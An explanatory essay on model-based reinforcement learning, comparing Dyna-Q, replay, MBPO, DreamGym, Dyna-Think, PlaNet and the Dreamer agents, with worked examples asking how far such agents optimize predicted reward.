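The model in tabular Dyna-Q returns the last outcome the agent observed, and the agent queries it only for actions it has already tried, so the simulated steps repeat transitions the agent has already experienced. An agent could get the same effect from experience replay, which stores past transitions in a buffer and applies the update to them again. DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, learned this way, and researchers usually call it model-free.

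van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, turned this into an argument against a common use of learned models. A perfect model that starts only from states the agent has really visited, and predicts a single step, produces the same updates as replay. An imperfect model should then do no better. When they gave both kinds of agent neural networks in a small maze, replay and Dyna-Q benefited about equally from extra updates per real step.

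They also showed that the model can make things worse. Suppose the agent estimates values as v(s) = w · x(s), where state 1 has the feature x = 1 and state 2 has x = 2. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight w is 0. Now suppose that the agent always starts its updates in state 1, the model always predicts a move to state 2, and γ is 0.99. Each update changes the weight by

w ← w + α (0.99 · 2w − w) = (1 + 0.98α) w

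With α = 0.1, the weight grows by 9.8 percent per update, and a starting error of 1 exceeds 100 after fifty updates. The weight keeps growing because raising the value of state 1 also raises the value of state 2, which the next update uses to calculate its target. Updates at state 2 would pull the weight back down, but the agent never makes any. Uniform replay of whole episodes avoids this problem for linear estimates because it also updates the states that transitions lead to. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that such divergence can happen, which doesn't mean that it usually does.

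Van Hasselt and colleagues' large-scale test compared SimPLe (simulated policy learning) with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learned to predict the screen in Atari games and trained its policy only on predicted frames. It did well after 102,400 real interactions per game, about two hours of play, and had beaten Rainbow. Van Hasselt's team suspected that Rainbow had replayed too little, so they made it replay 32 transitions after every real step instead of every fourth and ran it on the same 26 games. Its median score across the games matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25 percent higher by 100,000. It outscored SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones, which took more computation to produce.

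The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because van Hasselt and colleagues also lengthened Rainbow's returns from 3 steps to 20, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, SimPLe's earlier win is no longer evidence that imagined experience works better than remembered experience.

A model is more useful than a memory when the agent needs predictions that stored transitions can't supply. The agent can use it to search forward from the present state, even one it has never seen before. In a maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that deeper search before each move led to faster learning. Model errors also did less harm in search than in training updates. A false shortcut in a search sends the agent to a place where it can discover the mistake, while one in an update corrupts the stored values. A model can also run backward, predicting which state and action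 came before. In the same maze, the agent learned faster with backward planning than with one-step forward planning. When a backward model is wrong, it tends to predict a state that doesn't exist, and a wrong value for such a state matters less than one for a real state.

An agent can train on a world model's output and still work almost the same way as a model-free agent that replays stored experience, so having a world model is by itself weak evidence that an agent pursues reward. An engineer can edit the rewards in a replay buffer as well as those in a model. Editing a learned reward model would also change the rewards predicted for similar states that the agent has never visited.

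### Neural networks and short rollouts

In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991), Sutton wrote that Dyna's reactions will eventually be optimal, however deep a search the problem would otherwise require. He also foresaw the difficulty with tasks too large for a table, where Dyna depends on methods that generalize from examples. He called the capabilities of those methods a significant limitation.

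By 2019 those methods were neural networks. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), by Michael Janner and colleagues, uses a learned network to generate short rollouts and feeds them to SAC (soft actor-critic), an otherwise model-free algorithm. The online tutorial *Dyna* credits this arrangement with high sample efficiency on simulated robot bodies. Rollouts longer than one step take the agent beyond its stored experience, so the model can offer training data that replay can't. Keeping the rollouts short limits the compounding of prediction errors.

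The tutorial also counts Dreamer among Dyna's successors. Dreamer uses real experience only to train its world model, and its policy learns entirely from imagined rollouts, whereas Dyna's policy also learns directly from real experience.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have used language models in Dyna-style training both as the agent that learns and as the simulated world it learns in. They applied an early example, Deep Dyna-Q (2018), to booking movie tickets through dialogue. Newer agents operate websites and desktop programs, where real practice is slow and some mistakes, such as deleting an item, are permanent.

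Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, built DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Its world model, called the experience model, is a language model with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on recorded sessions from public benchmarks, along with another language model's explanations of why each action had led to the next state. While the agent trains, the experience model receives the task, the history so far, the agent's latest action and a few similar past transitions from a replay buffer. It generates written reasoning about what the action would do, then a short text description of the next page and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. PPO or GRPO then updates the agent on these rollouts as it would on real ones. GRPO is a close relative of PPO that has no critic and scores each attempt against other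 attempts at the same task.

The experience model also writes new tasks by varying ones where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because GRPO learns from differences in results between attempts at the same task.

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with both algorithms and measured success in the real benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated store, ALFWorld a set of household tasks, and WebArena a set of realistic websites. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and algorithm:

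| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real transitions | 59.9–68.1% | 47.0–81.1% | 4.8–7.3% |
| Simulated only | 58.1–68.3% | 40.5–72.7% | 9.1–14.5% |
| Simulated, then 5,000 real | 63.9–75.0% | 49.1–82.4% | 9.7–13.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe simulated training as on par with real training in the first two benchmarks. That is fair for WebShop but generous for ALFWorld, where simulated training did worse in all six combinations, by 2 to 9 points. The gain on WebArena is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed more than 85 percent of the tasks. The paper also mentions WebArena success rates above 30 percent, which contradicts its results table, although an improvement of over 30 percent relative to the baselines would fit. Simulated training also used real data indirectly, through the recorded sessions used to build the experience model.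 The last row is the most persuasive result, because a little real practice after the simulation usually beat sixteen times as much real practice alone.

Without the written reasoning, success fell from 63.9 to 55.8 percent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 percent on WebArena. DreamGym rewards the agent when the experience model judges that it has finished the task, so if that judgement is wrong, training reinforces whatever the agent did to get the reward. Testing on the real benchmarks helps prevent this from being mistaken for progress, but doesn't prevent the wrong behaviour from being reinforced.

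*Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Dyna but nearly reverses the design. It trains the policy on real sessions at a computer, and the agent does the simulation within its own reasoning. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, after GPT-4o had cut that reasoning down to the parts that bear on the chosen action, including any prediction of the action's effects. The smaller model then practised on real desktop tasks and was trained on what happened in two stages. The first stage improved its predictions, for example by teaching it to critique them, and the second trained it on the successful sessions.

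Yu and colleagues report that the finished agent performs about as well as R1, which has 685 billion parameters, while writing half as much text. They used a lenient score, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and tested only the five of the OSWorld benchmark's ten application areas that existing models could handle. They also found that agents with better world models performed better.

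DreamGym is closer to Sutton's idea, since it applies the same kind of update to simulated steps as to real ones, and the experience model isn't used when the trained agent acts. A Dyna-Think agent writes down what an action will lead to before taking it, which looks much more like decision-time planning if the forecast influences the action. The agent forecasts the next screen and possible mistakes, judged against the user's task, but doesn't estimate the reward it will receive in training.

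Both agents receive the task as part of their input, so a new instruction can change what they do on the next step. A new reward changes their behavior only through further training, as in Dyna-Q.

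## The first Dreamer: training a policy by backpropagation through a world model

Dyna uses its world model only to generate extra experience. Dreamer also differentiates through its model to compute the pathwise gradient, which it uses to train its policy. Hafner explains in *Introducing Dreamer* (2020) that model-free agents can't do this because they have no predicted states to differentiate through.

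Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 tasks in which it controls a simulated body, such as a pole on a cart or a two-legged walker, and receives only camera images as input. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000. Dreamer repeats each action for two steps, so it chooses 500 actions per episode. It starts with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode. Each update first trains the world model on stored experience, then trains the actor and critic in imagination.

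### A compact state learned from images

One picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, and drawing a new one for every imagined step would be slow. Dreamer works instead with a latent state sₜ, a much shorter list of numbers that it learns to compute. The world model has three parts that handle this state:

- The representation model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), computes the state from the previous state, the last action and the new image oₜ.
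- The transition model, q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the same state without the image.
- The reward model, q(rₜ | sₜ), predicts reward from the state.

Dreamer uses the representation model in the environment, where there is always a new image, and switches to the transition model in imagination, where there are no images.

Dreamer took this design from PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. They called it a recurrent state-space model. The latent state has two parts:

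hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

The first part, h, is the memory of a recurrent network, and the earlier states and actions determine it completely. The second part, z, is a random sample. PlaNet uses 200 numbers for h and 30 for z. The memory helps the model keep track of the cart when it rolls out of the camera's view. The random part lets the model represent several possible futures. PlaNet did worse without the memory and didn't learn at all without the random part. The PlaNet paper suggests that the tasks look random to an agent that can't see the full starting state, and that noise may also give the agent's plans a safety margin. It also warns that a planner can easily exploit the errors of a model with no randomness.

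Dreamer trains the world model to make the following quantity large, on average over stored sequences:

ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − KL[ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

The first term is high when another network, the decoder, can reconstruct the image from the latent state. The second is high when the reward model predicts the reward that the environment gave. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the state computed with the image differs from the state predicted without it. Reducing this divergence trains the transition model to predict what the camera will show. Dreamer needs the decoder only for this training.

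Most of what the model learns is therefore about the scene, not the reward. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model to predict only rewards, not images, Dreamer failed to learn the tasks. A third version, which learned to match states to images without reconstructing them, solved about half of the tasks.

The policy also takes the latent state as input. Training makes this state predictive of reward, so the policy receives the information that the reward model uses to predict the current reward. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from the latent states, which contained most of this information. Dreamer's policy therefore does not receive reward directly, but an estimate of it can be computed from the policy's input. The policy may not use this estimate. For example,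 it could balance a pole by responding only to the pole's angle.

### Fifteen steps and the critic

For each update, Dreamer takes 50 stored sequences of 50 steps, computes the latent state at every step, and starts an imagined rollout of 15 steps from each of these 2,500 states. That makes 37,500 imagined steps per update, or 3.75 million over the 100 updates between episodes, compared with the 500 choices Dreamer makes in each episode.

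The rollouts are too short to reach many of the rewards that matter, so Dreamer adds the critic's estimate. It could do this after any number of steps k. For the first state of a rollout, the estimate would be

Vₖ = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

where r̂ is predicted reward and v is the critic. A small k relies heavily on the critic, which may be wrong, especially early in training. A large k relies on a longer chain of predictions and on more random draws. Dreamer uses a weighted average of all fifteen, called the λ-return:

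Vλ = (1 − λ)(V₁ + λV₂ + λ²V₃ + … + λ¹³V₁₄) + λ¹⁴V₁₅

With λ = 0.95, V₁ gets 5 percent of the weight and V₁₅ about 49 percent. Dreamer calculates the same kind of average for the later states of the rollout, using the steps that remain.

The critic contributes more to the λ-return than one might expect from these weights. Suppose every step gives the same reward, the critic is accurate, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in Dreamer. The fifteen predicted rewards then supply about 10 percent of the λ-return at the start of a rollout, and the critic supplies the rest. The critic also learned from predicted rewards, so Dreamer is still training toward predicted reward, but most of that reward reaches the actor through the critic's estimates, which summarize earlier imagined rollouts.

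### From predicted reward back to the actor

The actor has parameters φ and the critic has parameters ψ. Their objectives are sums over all the states in a rollout:

Actor: choose φ to maximize E[ Σ Vλ(s) ]

Critic: choose ψ to minimize E[ Σ ½ (v(s) − Vλ(s))² ]

The critic's update treats Vλ as a fixed target. For the actor, Dreamer has to find out how Vλ changes with φ. Vλ depends on the predicted rewards and values, which depend on the imagined states, which depend on the actions. Each action is in turn a smooth function of two outputs of the actor, a mean μ and a spread σ:

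a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) · ε )

Here ε is a random draw from a normal distribution, and tanh squeezes the result between −1 and 1. Once the random draws are fixed, every step in the chain has a derivative. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in neural networks, works back from the rewards and values through the states and actions to φ. This gives the pathwise gradient, with the critic added at the end of the chain.

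Some model-free agents also differentiate through a learned value function. SAC, which MBPO trains on short rollouts, uses the gradient of its next action's estimated value to adjust its policy. It has no model to differentiate through, so that estimate must account for all the action's later consequences. Dreamer can differentiate through its transition model's predictions of those consequences for up to 15 steps.

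Dreamer holds the world model fixed while it trains the actor, as *Dream and Search to Control* (2020), a later paper on planning in Dreamer's latent space, also notes. This is essential because predicted return depends on the parameters of both the model and the policy. If the same update could change both, the easiest way to raise predicted return might be to make the reward model predict a high reward for every state. Instead, the world model learns only from recorded images and rewards, and the actor can raise predicted return only by acting differently, though it can still do so by exploiting the model's errors.

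The method suits continuous actions, such as setting how hard to turn a joint. A choice between left and right is discrete and has no derivative, so for video games Hafner and colleagues used an approximation that computes derivatives as if the choice were continuous. They acknowledged that agents trained only in a world model could not yet compete on such games. DreamerV2 later changed how the actor learns.

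When Dreamer acts, it runs the representation model once to update its latent state with the new image, then runs the actor once to get an action. During training, it also adds random noise to the action for exploration. It doesn't run the reward model or the critic while acting, and it doesn't roll the world model forward. Hafner calls this "decoupling planning and acting".

### Ancestors

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning through a differentiable model of the world. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trace their work to his papers from that year onward, which combined a recurrent world model with a controller. PILCO, described in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), also differentiated a policy's expected result through a learned model. Its model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates how uncertain each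 prediction is, and PILCO accounted for that uncertainty when evaluating a policy. PILCO learned fast enough to train on real robots.

In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) treated the randomness in an environment as a separate input so that they could differentiate through the rest. They computed gradients with a learned model, but along states the agent had actually observed, to keep the model's errors from compounding. Dreamer instead computes gradients along states its model predicts, so those errors can compound.

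Gradients through a world model can also be used to improve a plan directly, without training a stored policy. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden had one network propose a plan, then improved it by gradient descent through a chain of world models before the agent carried it out. Their method planned at decision time, whereas Dreamer applies the same mathematics to the parameters of a policy.

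### A two-step example

Suppose an agent stands on a number line at 0 and takes two steps. Its model predicts that the next state is s + a, and its reward model gives r̂(s) = −(s − 3)², so reward is highest at 3. The policy has one parameter and always takes the action a = θ. There is no discount and no critic. The agent will visit θ and then 2θ, so its predicted return is

J(θ) = −(θ − 3)² − (2θ − 3)²

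At θ = 1 the agent visits states 1 and 2, and the predicted return is −4 − 1 = −5. Backpropagation adds up each state's contribution to the gradient. The slope of predicted reward at state 1 is 4, and that state moves by 1 for each unit of θ, so it contributes 4. The slope at state 2 is 2, but that state moves by 2 because θ affects both actions, so it also contributes 4. The gradient is 8. With a step size of 0.05, θ rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The agent now visits 1.4 and 2.8, and the predicted return improves to −2.6.

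If the updates continue, θ settles at 1.8, with a return of −1.8. A planner with the same model would move 3 and then 0, for a return of 0. The policy can't match this because it has to take the same action twice. A policy that used the current state could learn to move by 3 − s and do as well as the planner, so the shortfall comes from the form of the policy, not from amortization itself.

Suppose an engineer moves the goal to 1 when θ is 1.4, by changing the reward model to r̂(s) = −(s − 1)². Without retraining, the policy still visits 1.4 and 2.8, for a return of −0.16 − 3.24 = −3.4. A planner using the edited model moves by 1 and then by 0, for a return of 0. The policy contains only the number 1.4, so it holds no record of the old goal at 3 or of the agent's training on reward.

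One update corrects most of the error. The gradient is now −8, so θ falls to 1.0 and the return rises to −1, without any steps in the real world. A full Dreamer would respond more slowly, because its critic would still contain values from the old goal. Since the critic supplies most of the λ-return, the first updates after the edit might push the actor further toward the old goal, just as Dyna-Q kept going forward while its table was out of date.

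### Does reward reinforce anything here?

In Turner's account, an agent acts, reward follows, and training makes similar actions more likely. The score-function gradient fits this description fairly well. If the agent at θ = 1 used that gradient with an accurate baseline and a little random variation in its actions, it would have to try something like 1.1, find that the return was better than −5, and then make 1.1 more likely. If it tried only the action 1, it would get the return it expected and learn nothing.

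The pathwise update in the example moves the agent's action from 1 to 1.4, although the agent has never taken the action 1.4 in the world or in imagination. It had only taken the action 1 and received −5, so it had no successful behaviour to strengthen. The update used the slope of the reward model, which indicates that larger steps would have been better.

The environment's reward also has a less direct role. Suppose Dreamer's walker stumbles into a stride that earns high reward. Real reward never enters the actor's update, so nothing directly makes those joint movements more likely. The reward model learns to predict high reward for similar states. Imagined rollouts that pass close enough to those states for the slope of the predicted reward to matter can then push the actor toward them, including rollouts that start where the agent has always acted differently.

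Training in imagination is therefore closer to planning than Turner's picture suggests. The update depends on how predicted reward would change if the agent acted differently, and a planner uses the same information. But this planning is very local. If the reward model in the example had a second, far higher peak at 20, too narrow to affect the slope near 3, θ would still settle at 1.8, whereas a search that tried large actions would find the higher peak. Dreamer samples its actions with noise, which widens the range somewhat, but it still compares small variations on what the policy already does.

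Turner's corrected claim, that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, covers this case. His argument that training builds on thoughts the agent already had is harder to apply, because the pathwise gradient brings in information from outside the policy. Still, the gradient is ultimately used to change φ, the policy's parameters. Dreamer's training procedure pursues predicted reward in a fairly strong sense, but it still produces a stored policy.

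### PlaNet: searching at every step

PlaNet has the same kind of world model as Dreamer but no actor and no critic. It chooses each action by a search called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run each sequence through the model once and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the 100 best sequences, and set the mean and spread of the distribution to match them.
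4. Repeat until there have been ten rounds, then take the first action of the final average.

After the next image arrives, PlaNet discards its plan and restarts the search from mean 0 and variance 1. Hafner and colleagues did this to keep the search from getting stuck near an old plan. It also makes PlaNet a purer decision-time planner than AlphaZero, whose search depends on what its network learned from earlier games. PlaNet carries over only its model and its current estimate of the state. It couldn't rank candidate sequences without its reward model, so by Turner's criterion it optimizes predicted reward. When PlaNet took the best of 1,000 sequences without refining them, it did worse on all six tasks.

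PlaNet's search takes 120,000 imagined steps per choice, or 60 million in an episode of 500 choices. That is sixteen times as many as Dreamer uses for its training updates between episodes. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer needed about 3 hours of computation per million environment steps, while PlaNet needed about 11. The difference in hours is smaller than sixteenfold, presumably because both agents also have to train the world model.

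### What the scores compare

After 5 million environment steps, Dreamer averaged 823 over the 20 tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet, and outscored PlaNet on every task. D4PG, the strongest model-free agent on these tasks at the time, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. Hafner converts these step counts into 28 hours of simulated time for Dreamer and 23 days for D4PG.

The averages make Dreamer look slightly better against D4PG than it was. D4PG has no scores for the two tasks with a four-legged body, and without those tasks Dreamer's average is 814. D4PG also did better on 12 of the 18 shared tasks, usually by a small margin, while Dreamer won the other six by large margins. On one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum called the acrobot, Dreamer scored 365 and D4PG 92. Dreamer still reached a similar level with a twentieth of the experience, which is a strong result for training in imagination.

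It would be easy to read the gap between 823 and 332 as evidence that a stored policy beats search. One problem is the number of steps for which each agent held an action. PlaNet's original version used a different number for each task, from 2 to 8. For a fair comparison on 20 tasks, Hafner and colleagues fixed it at 2 for both agents. This shortens how far PlaNet can look ahead. In the cart task, a plan of 12 actions used to cover 96 environment steps and now covered 24. Six tasks appear in both papers, where the original PlaNet had trained for 1,000 episodes, or a million steps:

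| Task | PlaNet, original (steps per action) | PlaNet, 2 steps per action | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 821 (8) | 313 | 834 |
| Reacher, easy | 832 (4) | 469 | 935 |
| Cheetah, run | 662 (4) | 496 | 895 |
| Finger, spin | 700 (2) | 495 | 499 |
| Cup, catch | 930 (4) | 456 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 951 (2) | 945 | 962 |
| Average | 816 | 529 | 848 |

On these tasks, the original PlaNet came within about 30 points of Dreamer with a fifth of the experience. Both versions of PlaNet held each action for two steps on the finger task, yet the score still got worse, so something else must differ between the two sets of runs. The original PlaNet also benefited from a setting chosen for each task, which Dreamer didn't need.

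The other problem is that PlaNet has no value function and ignores everything beyond its twelfth action. It scored almost nothing on some of the tasks where reward comes late or rarely, such as swinging up a pendulum, where it got 3 and Dreamer got 833. Searching further ahead doesn't easily fix this. When Hafner and colleagues gave the search a perfect simulator of the running cheetah, planning about 8 actions ahead worked best. Six was too short, and much longer plans did worse because there were too many possible sequences to search.

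Dreamer differs from PlaNet in two ways, because it has a stored policy and a critic and PlaNet has neither. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of Dreamer without the critic, which is a much closer match for PlaNet. It learned a policy from only the predicted rewards in the rollout. Like PlaNet, it was shortsighted and succeeded only on tasks that call for quick reactions, such as walking. With a horizon of 20 steps, the full Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on 4. The critic also made the results less sensitive to the length of the rollout, and Dreamer did well even with short rollouts.

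This suggests that the critic is the main source of Dreamer's higher scores. Measuring the effect of amortization would also require a planner with a critic, which the Dreamer paper doesn't include. The PlaNet paper had already suggested a value function as a possible improvement, and TD-MPC2 is a later planner that has one. The saving in computation is better evidence of amortization's benefit, since it comes directly from not searching.

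Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, ran a more direct test. They trained a policy partly to imitate a planner's actions and partly by ordinary reinforcement learning, then switched the planner off. The policy performed as well as the planner had. Imitation was necessary, because policies that learned from the planner's data by reinforcement learning alone did not reliably perform well without the planner.

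They also found that search can depend on a learned policy. With a perfect simulator and the true reward function, but only random candidate actions, the cross-entropy method scored 13 at making a small humanoid robot walk forward, where a good agent scores about 480. There were too many ways to move the robot's twenty joints, so a planner that worked only from reward at each step would hardly move it. Planning became useful when a learned policy suggested the candidates, particularly in the harder tasks with many goals.

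### A changed reward that neither agent could follow

In the number-line example, the planner adapted at once because the engineer gave it a correct reward model. Real agents have to learn about the change, and planners and agents with stored policies can both fail at this in the same way. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested PlaNet, a planner, and DreamerV2, which like Dreamer acts from a stored policy, on a simulated arm with two targets in opposite corners. At first one target gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 2. The researchers then lowered the larger reward to 1. After that, they let the agents practise only in a zone around this target, which the arm could not leave once inside, and tested them from starting positions everywhere.

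An agent that used its model well would learn from experience in the zone that the first target had become worse, remember that the other target gave a reward of 2, and head for that one from anywhere outside the zone. Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 did so. Wan and colleagues inspected DreamerV2's reward model. When the agent kept all its old experience, training on the outdated records left the predicted reward for the first target too high. When they cleared the old experience at the change, the prediction for that target became correct, but the network no longer predicted the rewards everywhere else correctly. They report similar results for PlaNet.

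The failure therefore doesn't show whether an agent plans when it acts. PlaNet searched at every step and still went wrong because its predictions were false. Wan and colleagues also tested simple tabular agents in a grid world, where forgetting is not a problem. An agent whose planning updates covered randomly chosen states adapted, but an otherwise identical agent that updated only its current state failed. Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from many kinds of stored states, which should help it adapt if its reward model is right.

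Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed only which records the agents kept. When a new observation came in, their version deleted only the oldest records of similar states. It judged similarity with a network trained at the start on random movements, which might not work in places that random movement doesn't reach. PlaNet, which searches before acting, and DreamerV2, which uses a stored policy, both adapted substantially better with this change.

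## DreamerV2, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: policy gradients inside the world model

The first Dreamer trained its actor by backpropagating predicted return through the world model. Later versions kept the world model, the imagined rollouts and the critic, but gradually stopped training the actor this way. By 2024, DreamerV3 was training its actor with REINFORCE, a model-free method, on rollouts from its world model. Turner says in a note that his essay is partly about REINFORCE, so the change makes it less clear which agents his argument covers.

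### Actions without a slope

Atari games have discrete actions, for which the first Dreamer needed approximate derivatives. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues also made the random part of DreamerV2's latent state discrete. It consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values, whereas the first Dreamer drew numbers from a normal distribution. The discrete version did better on 42 of 55 games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues don't know why, but one of their guesses is that discrete variables suit the sudden changes in these games, such as when the player enters a new room.

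Backpropagation then needs approximate derivatives for the states as well as the actions. DreamerV2 uses straight-through gradients. The model receives the sampled choice, such as "fire", during the rollout, but backpropagation calculates derivatives as if the model had received the probabilities of the choices instead. This always produces a gradient estimate, but the estimate is biased, so it can be wrong even when averaged over many samples.

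Suppose an action x is either 1 (fire) or 0 (wait), and the model's formula for reward is 4x² − 3x. Firing earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so the agent should fire more often. The slope of the formula is 5 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 0. If the agent currently fires 10 percent of the time, the average straight-through gradient is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2, so training makes the agent fire less often. Because x is never between 0 and 1, the agent's experience can't correct the slopes that the method relies on, though a learned model's slopes needn't be this misleading.

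REINFORCE uses only the predicted returns of choices that can really happen, so it doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is right on average but noisy. DreamerV2's training objective allows a mixture of the two, and the actor's parameters change so as to increase

E[ Σ ( ρ · A(sₜ) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + (1 − ρ) · Vλ(sₜ) + η · H ) ]

The advantage A(sₜ) is the λ-return minus the critic's estimate, and the program treats it as a fixed number. The first term therefore gives the REINFORCE update, while the second gives backpropagation through the model. H is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its choices more evenly, and η sets how strongly the agent favours high entropy to encourage exploration. Hafner and colleagues set ρ to 1 for Atari, which leaves only REINFORCE, and to 0 for continuous control, which leaves only backpropagation. They report that each choice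 worked substantially better in its own domain.

They also tested the two estimators separately on Atari, using a slightly earlier version of the agent that mixed them. Without REINFORCE, the agent did worse on 44 of 55 games and better on 5, and its median score fell from 1.64 to 0.69, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 1. Without backpropagation, it did worse on 24 games and better on 18. REINFORCE was responsible for most of the learning, but the mixture still had a small advantage over REINFORCE alone. The decision to drop backpropagation on Atari therefore seems to have been made more for simplicity than because of this experiment.

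With REINFORCE alone, DreamerV2 reached a median of 2.15 after 200 million frames, compared with 1.47 for Rainbow and 1.29 for IQN, another strong model-free agent. Medians can hide failures on many games, so Hafner and colleagues prefer to express each score as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1, and average the results. By that measure DreamerV2 still led but fell far short of the records, scoring 0.28 to IQN's 0.21 and Rainbow's 0.17.

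### REINFORCE on a single action

A one-step task shows how the two estimators differ. The agent picks a number a and receives the reward −(a − 3)², which is highest at a = 3. Its policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation 1. The expected reward is −5, so an accurate critic gives a baseline of −5. The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to μ is 4, so the agent should raise μ.

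REINFORCE doesn't know the formula for the reward. It multiplies the advantage by the derivative of ln π with respect to μ, which for this policy is simply a − 1:

| Action tried | Reward | Advantage | a − 1 | REINFORCE estimate | Pathwise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | −16 | −11 | −2 | 22 | 8 |

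Both updates raise μ, because action 2 turned out better than expected and the update moves μ toward it, while action 0 turned out worse and the update moves μ away from it. Both samples give exactly 4. The other samples give values from 0 to 22, and the average over many draws is 4.

Without the baseline, action 2 would give an estimate of −1 and action 0 an estimate of 9. These also average to 4, but the agent would move away from the better action whenever it tried only that one. The baseline halves the variance of the estimates in this task.

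The pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward at the action tried, and it also averages to 4. Its standard deviation is 2, while that of REINFORCE is about 6.5, so REINFORCE needs roughly ten times as many samples for the same precision. A real robot would have to make roughly ten times as many trips, but a world model can generate the extra samples with computation alone. DreamerV2 trained its Atari policy on 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 times the 50 million inputs it received from each game. With that many samples, REINFORCE's main weakness, its high variance, is much less of a problem.

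### DreamerV3: one method for both kinds of action

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, designed to learn very different tasks without anyone adjusting its settings. By the preprint's April 2024 revision, DreamerV3 used REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions. It also does so in the *Nature* version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025).

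The *Nature* paper doesn't explain why DreamerV3 replaced backpropagation with REINFORCE for continuous control, where DreamerV2 had done substantially better with backpropagation, and its summary of changes from earlier versions omits the switch. A plausible reason is that REINFORCE suits the aim of using one configuration for all tasks. It needs only the sizes of the returns, which DreamerV3 puts on a common scale.

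The agent measures the spread S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its imagined returns and divides each advantage by S, or by 1 if S is less than 1. If imagined returns spread over 500 points, an advantage of 50 becomes 0.1. If the agent has barely found any reward and the spread is 0.01, the advantages stay unchanged. Dividing by 0.01 would multiply them by 100, even though they might only be errors in the critic. Keeping them small gives the entropy term more influence, so the agent keeps exploring.

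An early problem with DreamerV3 shows how predicted reward can differ from real reward. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a randomly initialized reward model and critic can predict large rewards before the agent has learned anything, which delays learning. They fixed this by making both networks output zero at the start of training. Without this change, the actor would have learned to earn nonexistent rewards until the environment's rewards corrected the predictions.

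Real reward also reaches the actor more directly in DreamerV3 than in the first Dreamer. The critic that Hafner and colleagues described in January 2023 learned only from imagined rollouts. By the April 2024 revision, it also learned from recorded experience, at 0.3 times the weight, using the rewards the environment had given. The critic's estimates enter the actor's λ-returns. An engineer who wanted to change what DreamerV3 learns to do would therefore have to edit the recorded rewards as well as the reward model. Otherwise the critic would receive conflicting targets.

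DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, and outperforms PPO, the other algorithm that Turner's note names, in every group. PPO runs about ten times faster at a typical setting, so the comparison is uneven in computing time. DreamerV3 learns more from each step in the environment by training on it repeatedly. On Atari100k, which allows only two hours of play per game, EfficientZero, an agent that searches before it acts, still scored higher. EfficientZero also resets game levels early, which makes the two agents difficult to compare.

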